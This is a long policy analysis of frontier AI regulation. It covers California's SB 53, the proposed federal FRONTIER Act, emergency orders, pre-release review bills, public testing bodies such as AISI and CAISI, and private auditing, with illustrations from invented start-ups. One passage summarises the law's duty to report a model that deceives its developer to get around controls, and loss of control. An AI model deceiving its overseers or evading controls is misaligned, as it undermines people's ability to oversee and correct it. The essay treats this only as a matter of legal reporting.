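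New York and Illinois have followed the same model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act differs mainly in its reporting deadline and penalties. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident and could face penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also register with the state. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the only experience so far is one year in California.

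### The permission and standard-setting channels

SB 53 gives officials almost no power to favour incumbents by withholding permission. Alder can finish a model, publish its report and start selling the model the same day, without waiting for a state official to read the report. An official who dislikes Alder, or who has only dealt with its larger rivals, can't delay the release.

Large developers can still influence the industry's standards because they write their own frameworks. The California legislature found that the major developers had already made such frameworks an "industry best practice", and it largely turned that practice into law. SB 53 also requires a framework to describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and because the industry has only about five laboratories, those five determine the consensus.

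This does little to keep competitors out for now. A newcomer that reaches the top tier has the same freedom to write its own framework, and it can read everyone else's first. The immediate danger is that the frameworks will be too weak. Incumbents could become entrenched later if an agency or a court treats their practices as the minimum for any responsible developer.

Large developers seem comfortable with disclosure. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, said both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing. Companies also want a single federal rule instead of several state ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. The June 2026 draft that preceded the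 FRONTIER Act would have been familiar to them because its framework duties "closely track the state laws", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The companies' support for disclosure is a better reason to worry that the rules are weak than that they entrench incumbents. A critic could reasonably suspect that the companies support disclosure because they already do most of it, so it would cost them little. But it also costs Alder little, and a start-up with one lawyer gains more from a single national rule than Google does.

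### Compliance since January 2026

In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law. It claimed that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. Fortune reported that the company considered the framework's wording ambiguous and thought the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

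OpenAI may have been right about what it meant, but it wrote the disputed sentence and was also the first to decide how to read it. A watchdog can complain about this but can't sue, because only the attorney general can enforce the law.

The public can't see much of the rest of the record. SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risks and whistleblowers' reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual account of the incidents it has reviewed, but the first isn't due until 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymous, aggregated information. Readers may still be able to guess which company an incident involved because there are so few developers, which gives officials a reason to include little detail.

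Some alarming incidents may not be reportable. Under the law, a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless they designed a test to provoke the deception. If a break-in like the one at Hugging Face injures nobody and falls well short of a catastrophe, the developer has to report it only if it involved reportable deception by the model.

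The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement, so any loss of control of a frontier model or unauthorised access to its weights would be a reportable incident. This is a clear improvement because regulators need to hear about near misses, and reporting one places very little burden on a small company.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score what developers publish, provides an independent baseline for public disclosure from just before SB 53 took effect. Companies averaged about 41 out of 100 in December 2025, down from 58 in 2024, but the researchers had changed their questions, so the fall may partly reflect a harder test. They also score subjects that SB 53 does not cover, such as training data. A higher score in a later edition would therefore be only weak evidence that the law had worked.

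### When the truth is bad enough

Suppose that Cedar, the invented company with $700 million in revenue, publishes a framework promising to test whether its models can help a non-expert make a pathogen and to add a filter if they can. Its new model can, so Cedar adds the filter, finds that it misses one dangerous request in ten, publishes that figure and releases the model. Cedar has kept its promise and told the truth, so SB 53 gives the attorney general no grounds to sue. The legislature seems to have known this, since it wrote that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

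Now suppose Cedar had promised a filter that misses at most one request in a thousand. Releasing the same model would then violate the law, and Cedar could owe up to $1 million. SB 53 punishes a company for breaking a strict promise but not for making a weak one, so a cautious lawyer would advise Cedar to promise less, or to word its promise too vaguely for anyone to prove a violation.

Cedar could also change its promise. If it relaxed its framework on 1 March and released the model on 2 March, it would have until 31 March to publish the new version and its reasons. Journalists and rivals would probably notice the convenient timing once the change was published, but by then people would have been using the model for four weeks.

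Disclosure can still improve safety without a legal minimum. A hospital might refuse to buy from Cedar after reading about the filter, and a victim's lawyer could use the figure in court. Legislators would also learn what good developers do, which they need to know before they can write a sensible standard. All of this works best when a developer's customers bear the risk. Someone who buys Cedar's model to write advertisements has little reason to care how well it blocks questions about pathogens, because the people a pathogen would harm are mostly not Cedar's customers.

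### Minimum rules for frameworks

The FRONTIER Act would let officials decide what a framework must contain. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to issue "minimum requirements" for frameworks and would have to review them at least once a year. The requirements would have to cover every subject the bill lists, including risk thresholds, outside assessment and the security of unreleased weights.

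The phrase is ambiguous. Officials might only require every framework to have a section on, say, weight security, which Cedar could fill with another weak promise, or they might require a certain level of security. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as "narrow", which suggests the first reading, but the bill doesn't specify which is correct.

There may also be no penalty for a framework that falls short of the minimum requirements. Trahan's summary says that frameworks must meet them, but the section of the July text that creates the duty to have a framework doesn't mention them, and the penalties apply only to violations of that section. A court might read that section together with the minimum requirements, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

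The FRONTIER Act is in one respect weaker than SB 53, the California law it is meant to displace. SB 53 covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. The federal bill penalises developers' false statements only in three filings: a model's transparency report (if the developer knowingly misled readers), a large developer's registration statement, and the report a very large developer files after an outside assessment. A chief executive who exaggerated the company's safeguards in a speech could violate the California rule but not the federal one.

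Official minimum standards would stop Cedar from setting its own standards too low, but they would also increase the risk that standard-setting harms newcomers. The bill directs developers to draw on "widely-accepted" industry approaches, and officials writing the minimum would naturally start there too. If one laboratory uses a 200-person security team and the rule requires something similar, that laboratory pays nothing extra while its smaller rivals pay a great deal. Officials could limit this by specifying a result, such as how often a filter may fail, and letting each company choose how to achieve it. They can do that only where someone can measure the result, so some rules would have to prescribe methods.

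### Emergency orders

IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that the June draft of the bill gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release. The July text still requires no advance approval, but it lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The Secretary can start by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too immediate to allow it. The order takes effect as soon as the Secretary serves it on the developer, which then has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order. A provisional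 order lasts at most 45 days and a final order at most 90, though the Secretary can renew a final order based on a new finding.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison. Except on constitutional grounds, a developer couldn't challenge a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A federal court in Washington could then set aside the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

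A 45-day order would cost Alder, which has a single model, about $5 million in revenue before any ordinary court review. An incumbent could keep selling its other models. The permission channel therefore still operates to a small extent, but only for a developer whose model officials have singled out and can give reasons for stopping. Every other newcomer can go ahead without asking. If the Secretary does nothing, the model stays on the market, whereas under a licensing system it would stay off the market until approved.

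The power is broader than its name suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this definition covers a model that could foreseeably help someone make a pathogen, even if nobody is planning an attack. A Secretary who wanted to protect a favoured company could try to use this wording against a competitor. The duties to publish final orders and send every order to Congress would make that harder, but Congress should also specify how likely the harm must be and how soon it must be expected.

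A defined power can also protect developers. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*, from Rep. Lieu's office, mentions White House clampdowns in 2026 on advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic. LawAI, a legal research institute, criticised a government response to an AI company for relying on improvised and possibly unlawful authority and giving the company no due process. The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would probably help newcomers most, since large companies can more easily get a meeting at the White House when officials are improvising.

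Emergency orders work well with disclosure, because the Secretary could use Cedar's own report about its leaky filter as evidence for an order. The weakness is that Cedar can publish the report at the moment of release, so officials may not start reading it until the model is already in use. They can still have a hosted model withdrawn, but they can't recall published weights.

Congress could require the most capable developers to submit their reports two weeks before release, but let them release without waiting for an answer. If the price of a given capability falls tenfold in a year, as Ball expected, the price a developer could charge would fall by about 8% in those two weeks. That loss seems reasonable for a model whose weights nobody can take back, and officials would still have to act to stop the release.

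### The return of approval in 2026

Several members of Congress want to go further and make government review compulsory. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already proposed this in a 2025 bill. It would have forced developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* reports that the bill used the 10^26 threshold and set fines of at least $1 million a day.

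President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asked agencies to design a voluntary review framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that the framework authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objected that a purely voluntary framework would leave AI "the Wild West". In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, he praised developers that had worked with the government after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, but didn't trust every future developer to do the same.

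Gottheimer introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November with a Republican, Mike Lawler. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. They would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for this, extendable once by another 30, and the developer would generally have to implement its recommendations before release.

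Gottheimer said the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The bill is still a form of licence, because a developer that rejects the recommendations generally can't release its model. But the developer may release the model if the government misses its deadline, which is an important safeguard against delay.

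The deadline limits what a newcomer can lose. Ball estimates that a 30-day wait would reduce the price a model could fetch by about 17%, a 60-day wait by about 32%, and a six-month wait by about two thirds. But with a deadline, a dangerous model could go on sale because the NSA was short of staff. Congress could reduce that risk by paying for enough reviewers, which would be better than removing the deadline.

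The effect on Alder would depend on the recommendations. Fixing a faulty filter would cost it little, but a requirement to monitor every user would rule out publishing the model's weights. A review before release would also come too late for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover large developers' internal use, so on this point the disclosure laws reach further than the approval bill.

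Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a much stricter approach. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. A company that broke the ban or the pause would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders, who announced the legislation on 3 September, was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

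The summary defines superintelligence partly as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The word usually means something far beyond human ability, so this bar is surprisingly low, and a strict regulator might decide that leading models already meet it. The new agency would then supervise the destruction of those models, and the bill would hurt incumbents more than any other proposal in Congress.

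If existing models fell outside the definition, the effect on competition could be the opposite. Companies that already had advanced models could presumably keep selling them during the pause, while a newcomer couldn't train one. The pause has no fixed length because it depends on how quickly a new department can hire staff and write rules. The pause would also stop incumbents from extending their lead, but Alder couldn't build the model it needs to repay its investors.

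Sanders and Casar would probably accept a few years of weaker competition to prevent superintelligence from disempowering humanity, and if the danger is as great as they believe, they should. The case against their bill therefore has to be mostly about whether the danger is that great and whether a pause would reduce it. A government worried about narrower dangers, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen, can get much of the protection from early reports and emergency orders, provided it has people who can tell from a report or a test that a model is dangerous.

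## Evaluation by public bodies

A developer's safety report may leave out a test that would have found a danger, so officials need a way to check it. Several governments now test frontier models themselves. Public testers don't rely on developers for fees, and small developers don't have to pay for the tests. But the British and American testing bodies need developers' consent to test their models. They also hire senior staff from those developers and answer to politicians who may prefer a particular result.

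### From access to publication

Evaluators first need access to the model. With black-box access, they can only send the model prompts and read its answers, much as a customer does. White-box access lets them study its internal workings, and grey-box access falls in between. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, divide the work that follows into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. To find out whether a model can help a non-expert make a pathogen, for example, evaluators would write tasks and decide what result would be worrying. They would then run the model on the tasks, probably with extra tools to bring out its full ability, and ask biologists whether the answers would really help. They would report the results to the developer, to other officials or to the public.

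None of these steps prevents a release, though some safety agencies do have that kind of influence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main American tester of AI models, can only test and advise.

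In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI, which is part of the department, had apparently tested one of them only days earlier. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet secretaries and business leaders. The Treasury secretary and the president's chief of staff then pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, support that a start-up would be unlikely to get.

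There is a good case for keeping the tester separate from the official who can block a model. Developers will probably share more with a body that can't punish them, and the tester has less reason to adjust its findings to suit a decision. But the official then needs some obligation to consider those findings. Congress could require the Secretary of Commerce to answer any serious finding in writing. That would fit well with the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act without delaying other developers' models.

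### Britain, the United States and the EU

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI test models by agreement with developers. The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, has legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute of its own; part of a government department | No statute of its own; part of the Commerce Department | The AI Act; part of the European Commission |
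| Money | About £66 million a year | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total | Commission staff, who can appoint outside experts |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | By legal demand, with fines for refusal |
| Control over publication | The institute and its department | The administration, which stopped publication in June 2026 | The Commission, under confidentiality rules |

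AISI's budget figure comes from Mint's *AI oversight*. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government has since promised the institute another £120 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. On that basis, Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's because it also counts the loan. CAISI's budget is small on either count. At $2 per chip-hour, $10 million would pay for about 6% of the training run of Alder, the invented start-up with $40 million in revenue.

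The AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model if the developer's documents leave its compliance unclear, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the model's programming interface or other technical means. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alder, the maximum fine would be more than a third of its revenue. The Commission could not impose these fines before August 2026, so it is too early to judge how well it will use them.

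In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law and $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need about $100 million. An earlier draft of his would have authorised that amount for each year from 2027 to 2029, according to his office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

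### What public money solves

An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be hired again. A company can't replace a public tester for being strict. Public funding also removes most of the advantage that testing costs give incumbents, because developers pay only for the staff time needed to set up the test. Officials can also examine models that nobody else would pay to have tested, such as a small model below the compute threshold that shows signs of being dangerous.

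Industry fees may cover part of the cost of public evaluation. Obernolte's draft would also have let CAISI charge fees to large frontier developers and private assessors, and Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees. A fee fixed by law doesn't make a company the evaluator's client, since the company can't withhold it after a bad result. But the fee could still burden a newcomer. If Alder and the five leading laboratories split a $100 million budget equally, Alder would owe nearly $17 million, over 40% of its revenue. The draft would have avoided this by limiting developer fees to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

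Free testing can give incumbents an advantage. CAISI works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). A bank choosing a model may feel safer with one that government scientists have examined, which a start-up without an agreement can't offer. Any company that trains a frontier model should be able to have it tested on the same terms.

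### When a public body should do the testing

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, almost all American, including those for aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software, radio devices and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves when the risks were uncertain, when failure could badly harm outsiders, when checking a company's claims was expensive, and when the audit involved sensitive information. The researchers call this combination "criticality". Public bodies were also more involved in concentrated markets, which have fewer companies to audit.

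They derive a three-step procedure from these cases. A government first asks whether an audit is critical. If it is, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should carry it out. If it isn't, the government asks who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently. It then picks the type of auditor that fits. For frontier AI, public bodies would take part directly in grey- and white-box tests for dangers such as help with weapons. Private auditors under public oversight could check a developer's management, most of its security and its scores on standard benchmarks.

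The procedure requires far more people than CAISI has. Stein and colleagues scaled the staff of existing regulators to an American AI industry with $25 billion in revenue. They estimated 100 to 200 people based on medical device regulation, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. They describe these as rough first estimates. Scaling by revenue is especially crude, because the estimates would double if revenue did, even if the same five laboratories released the same number of models. Even so, AISI seems to be near the low end of the range and CAISI is probably below it.

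As Stein and colleagues make clear, the study describes who audits in each industry and doesn't measure how well they do it. It shows that governments often take charge of auditing dangerous products that involve secrets, but not that they should. The argument from concentration also has a drawback for newcomers, because public testing is most practical while there are only a few laboratories. If there were more, a small public body would have to leave some models untested or make developers wait, which would hurt newcomers most. Waiting matters much less if developers can release their models in the meantime, which is a good reason to keep testing separate from mandatory approval.

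### Consent, staff and borrowed methods

A laboratory that gives AISI or CAISI access to its model can offer less access next time if it dislikes the result. The evaluators know this, so the laboratory doesn't need to make a threat. AISI may also need the agreement of its government's allies. In October 2026, Britain's AI minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

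A legal right of access would fix most of this with little burden on newcomers. Congress could let CAISI test any model above the compute threshold, before or after release, without giving it power to delay release. Obernolte's draft did not go that far, as its summary mentions a right of access for private assessors but none for CAISI.

Staffing is a harder problem, because public evaluators recruit from frontier laboratories. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Governments hire people with this experience because they know where a model's weaknesses are likely to be. Evaluators who hope to join a laboratory later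 are more worrying than those who have left one, because they might go easy on its models. However, a laboratory might well prefer to hire somebody who had found serious flaws in its models.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", since they could easily earn more in private companies. Under this plan, people would move both from companies into government and back again. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested making officials wait before joining a company they used to regulate. A long wait could put off the recruits Kratsios wants, because an engineer who serves for two years and then can't work at a laboratory for another two has spent four years away from laboratory work in a field that changes very fast. Higher pay would help, and Obernolte's draft would have allowed it. It would also be sensible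 to make new staff sell their shares in AI companies and to keep them off tests of their former employer, since with five laboratories, somebody from OpenAI could still test the other four.

Evaluators also borrow methods from the laboratories, which have worked with frontier models the longest. The tests could then favour models built like the laboratories' own, or be too easy. But the laboratories' lead in testing is smaller than their lead in building models. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even when they only book a flight. An evaluator who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake made during the booking. Public bodies can develop many of the tests themselves, and Stein and colleagues recommend that they gain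 the expertise by carrying out tests directly.

### The government of the day

CAISI's record in 2026 is the best argument against relying on a public tester. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. Burns's successor left after about three months. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

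By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it still had no permanent director. Two former officials told Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money. Both could be right, but even a well-funded centre would be of little use to anyone outside the government if it couldn't publish its findings.

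The Burns case also shows that a government can use a rule against the revolving door for political ends. If it dislikes one laboratory, it can remove that laboratory's former employees and keep those from other laboratories. Applying the same recusal rule to all staff would at least make this harder.

AISI has been much more stable, but it also has no statutory basis, so a future minister could presumably stop it publishing too. The British government also has other reasons to stay on good terms with the laboratories. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association techUK, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in model credits and access to a new British biosecurity initiative. None of this goes to AISI, but it may be worth more than the institute's extra £120 million. techUK had lobbied for more AISI funding, and OpenAI has asked American policymakers to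 put more money into CAISI. The industry doesn't see either body as much of a threat, perhaps because they do useful work or because they can't block anything.

Legislation could protect a public tester from some of this pressure. The House bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but a fixed term for the director and a duty to publish would do more to protect its findings.

### Whether bad news proves independence

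OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found, as Transformer notes, but none from CAISI. This might seem to suggest that AISI is independent and CAISI isn't.

The list is good evidence that AISI's staff are skilled and look hard for problems. It is weaker evidence of independence, because a developer usually wants to hear about flaws before release so that it can fix them and tell customers that government experts tested the model. The developer also writes the document, so if AISI found ten flaws and the company could fix only seven before release, it could list those seven and readers would not know about the other three. A finding that delayed a launch or contradicted the company's public statements would be stronger evidence of independence.

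CAISI's absence from the documents doesn't prove that it defers to the laboratories. It has far fewer staff, and it may have found flaws that never became public. Nor would a harsh report necessarily prove the opposite. CAISI also evaluates foreign models, and a damning report on a Chinese model would probably please both the White House and American laboratories, while one on Anthropic might also please the White House.

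A better sign would be a rule, set before anyone knows the results, that the public body must publish a summary of every test within, say, 60 days, including tests that found nothing. Developers could ask it to leave out details that would help an attacker, but not the conclusion. Readers could then compare laboratories and would have more reason to believe a favourable report.

### Hassabis's standards body

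In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a partly public, partly private standards body. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that is funded by American stockbrokers and polices them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts this with Amodei's proposal for a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release.

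Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggests that laboratories should at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would classify models as frontier by their scores on a set of benchmarks and exempt all others.

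His text gives only partial answers about who would control the body:

- **Money.** Funding "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry", so that the body could attract the best engineers and pay for computing.
- **Board.** It would include independent technical experts and representatives of open source. Hassabis doesn't say who would hold the other seats or who would appoint the members. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a critical post on a personal blog, reads him as excluding laboratory executives, but he never rules them out.
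- **Tests.** The body would develop the first ones "in consultation with Frontier Labs". Eventually it should write its own and keep them secret, so that developers can't train their models to pass. He gives no date for the change.

The blog calls for public funding, secret tests from the first day, and rules on thresholds and conflicts of interest written into law or public regulations. The secret tests and the rules would clearly improve Hassabis's proposal. AISI and CAISI already have experience of testing frontier models, so a new body needn't begin with tests that the laboratories helped to write. The case for public funding is less clear. If Congress will provide only $10 million a year, a compulsory levy on the largest developers would probably produce a stronger tester. A contribution that developers were free to reduce would be much worse, and Hassabis doesn't specify whether payment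 would be compulsory.

Any organisation, including a newcomer, could become a "Frontier Lab" by meeting the benchmarks, without an invitation from existing Frontier Labs. But Hassabis expects the title to carry "significant prestige", so cautious customers might avoid a company without it, much as websites dropped small vendors after the GDPR.

He also wants tests to ensure good practices, such as models producing reasoning that people can read. There are sound safety reasons for this. But such a standard could favour incumbents without anyone intending it, because a newcomer with a better model that reasons in some other form would have to redesign it or stay out of the American market.

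The body might also coordinate a slowdown among frontier laboratories. Although this sounds like the "cartel" that David Sacks warned about, it would exempt everyone behind the frontier and so help smaller companies catch up, at least until they met the benchmarks themselves.

### The case for a new agency

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues that FINRA works only because it enforces nearly a century of federal securities law and because the SEC oversees and approves what it does. The paper cites Better Markets, a group that found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support. It argues that a standards body for AI would have no comparable federal law to enforce, so it would mostly apply rules it had written with the industry's help.

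In their article of 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart call on Congress to create a new expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition, and protect data from surveillance and theft. They think special laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but that these don't address the markets AI depends on, including cloud computing, search engines and app stores. They call this neglect "regulatory debt", by analogy with shortcuts in software that make each later change harder. They also object to how the White House dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI in June, when informal negotiations ended the restrictions on both companies within weeks.

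The competition powers are the most attractive part for a newcomer. Alder may care less about the cost of a safety test than about whether a cloud company that sells a rival model will rent it enough chips at a fair price, and CAISI can do nothing about that. Giving safety testing its own agency would also take it out of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to promote economic growth. Some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy or another department for a similar reason.

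Incumbents would also have more reason to influence appointments to a broad agency, because the same officials would decide on safety tests, data rules and competition. Its safety and competition goals could conflict, for instance if the only serious challenger to the leading laboratories had a dangerous model. A president could still put pressure on the agency unless Congress protected its leaders from dismissal and the courts upheld that protection.

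Altman asked the Senate for a new agency in 2023, and three years later the country still doesn't have one. A much shorter bill could give CAISI a right of access, a fixed term for its director and a duty to publish. Congress could pass that bill while it debates the agency, which could later take over CAISI's staff and tests.

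## Independent third-party audits

Public testers such as CAISI have too few staff to examine every frontier developer closely, so several laws and bills give much of the work to private auditors. A private auditor can spend months inside a company and doesn't report to the White House. But the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. An experiment with pollution auditors in India measured how much harm this arrangement can do and tested a remedy. AI bills so far include only a small part of that remedy.

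### Compliance and adequacy

An outside assessor can carry out a compliance audit, which checks whether a developer does what its frontier AI framework promises, or an adequacy assessment, which judges whether those promises would make its models safe enough. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the two to marking an essay, where a professor can see at a glance whether the student addressed the question but has to do much more work to judge the argument.

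Cedar, a hypothetical company whose filter misses one in ten dangerous pathogen requests, would pass a compliance audit because it added the filter it had promised and accurately reported the miss rate. An adequacy assessor would consider whether that rate is tolerable and would probably conclude that it isn't.

Compliance audits are still useful. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, the public had only the company's word for what the disputed sentence meant. An auditor with access to internal records could have checked whether staff had interpreted the sentence the same way before anyone complained. But like SB 53's penalties, compliance audits give developers an incentive to promise little.

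An adequacy assessment avoids this problem but needs its own standard. In the July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, the standard is whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as mitigation that makes a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, accounting for the probability and size of both.

Suppose an assessor expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits, and the only catastrophe it could cause would do $1 trillion of damage. If the assessor weighs the benefits against the damage multiplied by its probability, the model passes with a 4% chance of catastrophe and fails with a 6% chance. It is hard to imagine a test that could distinguish between those two probabilities, so the assessor would have enormous discretion. Many people would also be surprised that a 4% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster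 could count as acceptable.

The definition could even favour incumbents. A model with 100 million users has larger anticipated benefits than an equally risky model with one million, so the more popular model could pass with weaker safeguards. This affects only the very large developers that need an adequacy assessment, but a company that has just entered that tier would compete with much bigger ones. Congress could avoid the problem by setting a maximum level of risk that applies regardless of commercial benefit.

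### Who controls the auditor

People often treat an auditor's independence as a question of who pays, but a developer can influence an audit in several other ways. Five powers matter:

- **Selection.** A developer that chooses its auditor can pick a lenient one without ever asking for a favour.
- **Payment.** An auditor that depends on one client's fees has a lot to lose by upsetting it.
- **Licensing.** A government licence can keep out unqualified auditors, but licensed auditors may still compete to please their clients.
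- **Access.** An auditor that sees only what the developer shows it can honestly reach the wrong conclusion.
- **Dismissal.** A developer that can replace its auditor after a bad report doesn't need to threaten anyone, because the auditor already knows.

An audit system can look independent on one criterion and fail on the rest. The one in Gujarat, a heavily industrialised state in western India, did reasonably well on licensing but badly on the selection, payment and dismissal of auditors.

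### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit. The private auditors in the study visited each plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The rules appeared to provide strong safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed inaccurate reports. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row.

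Regulators, auditors and plants nevertheless agreed that the reports were unreliable. A plant could buy one for as little as $200 to $300. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for two years, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

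1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

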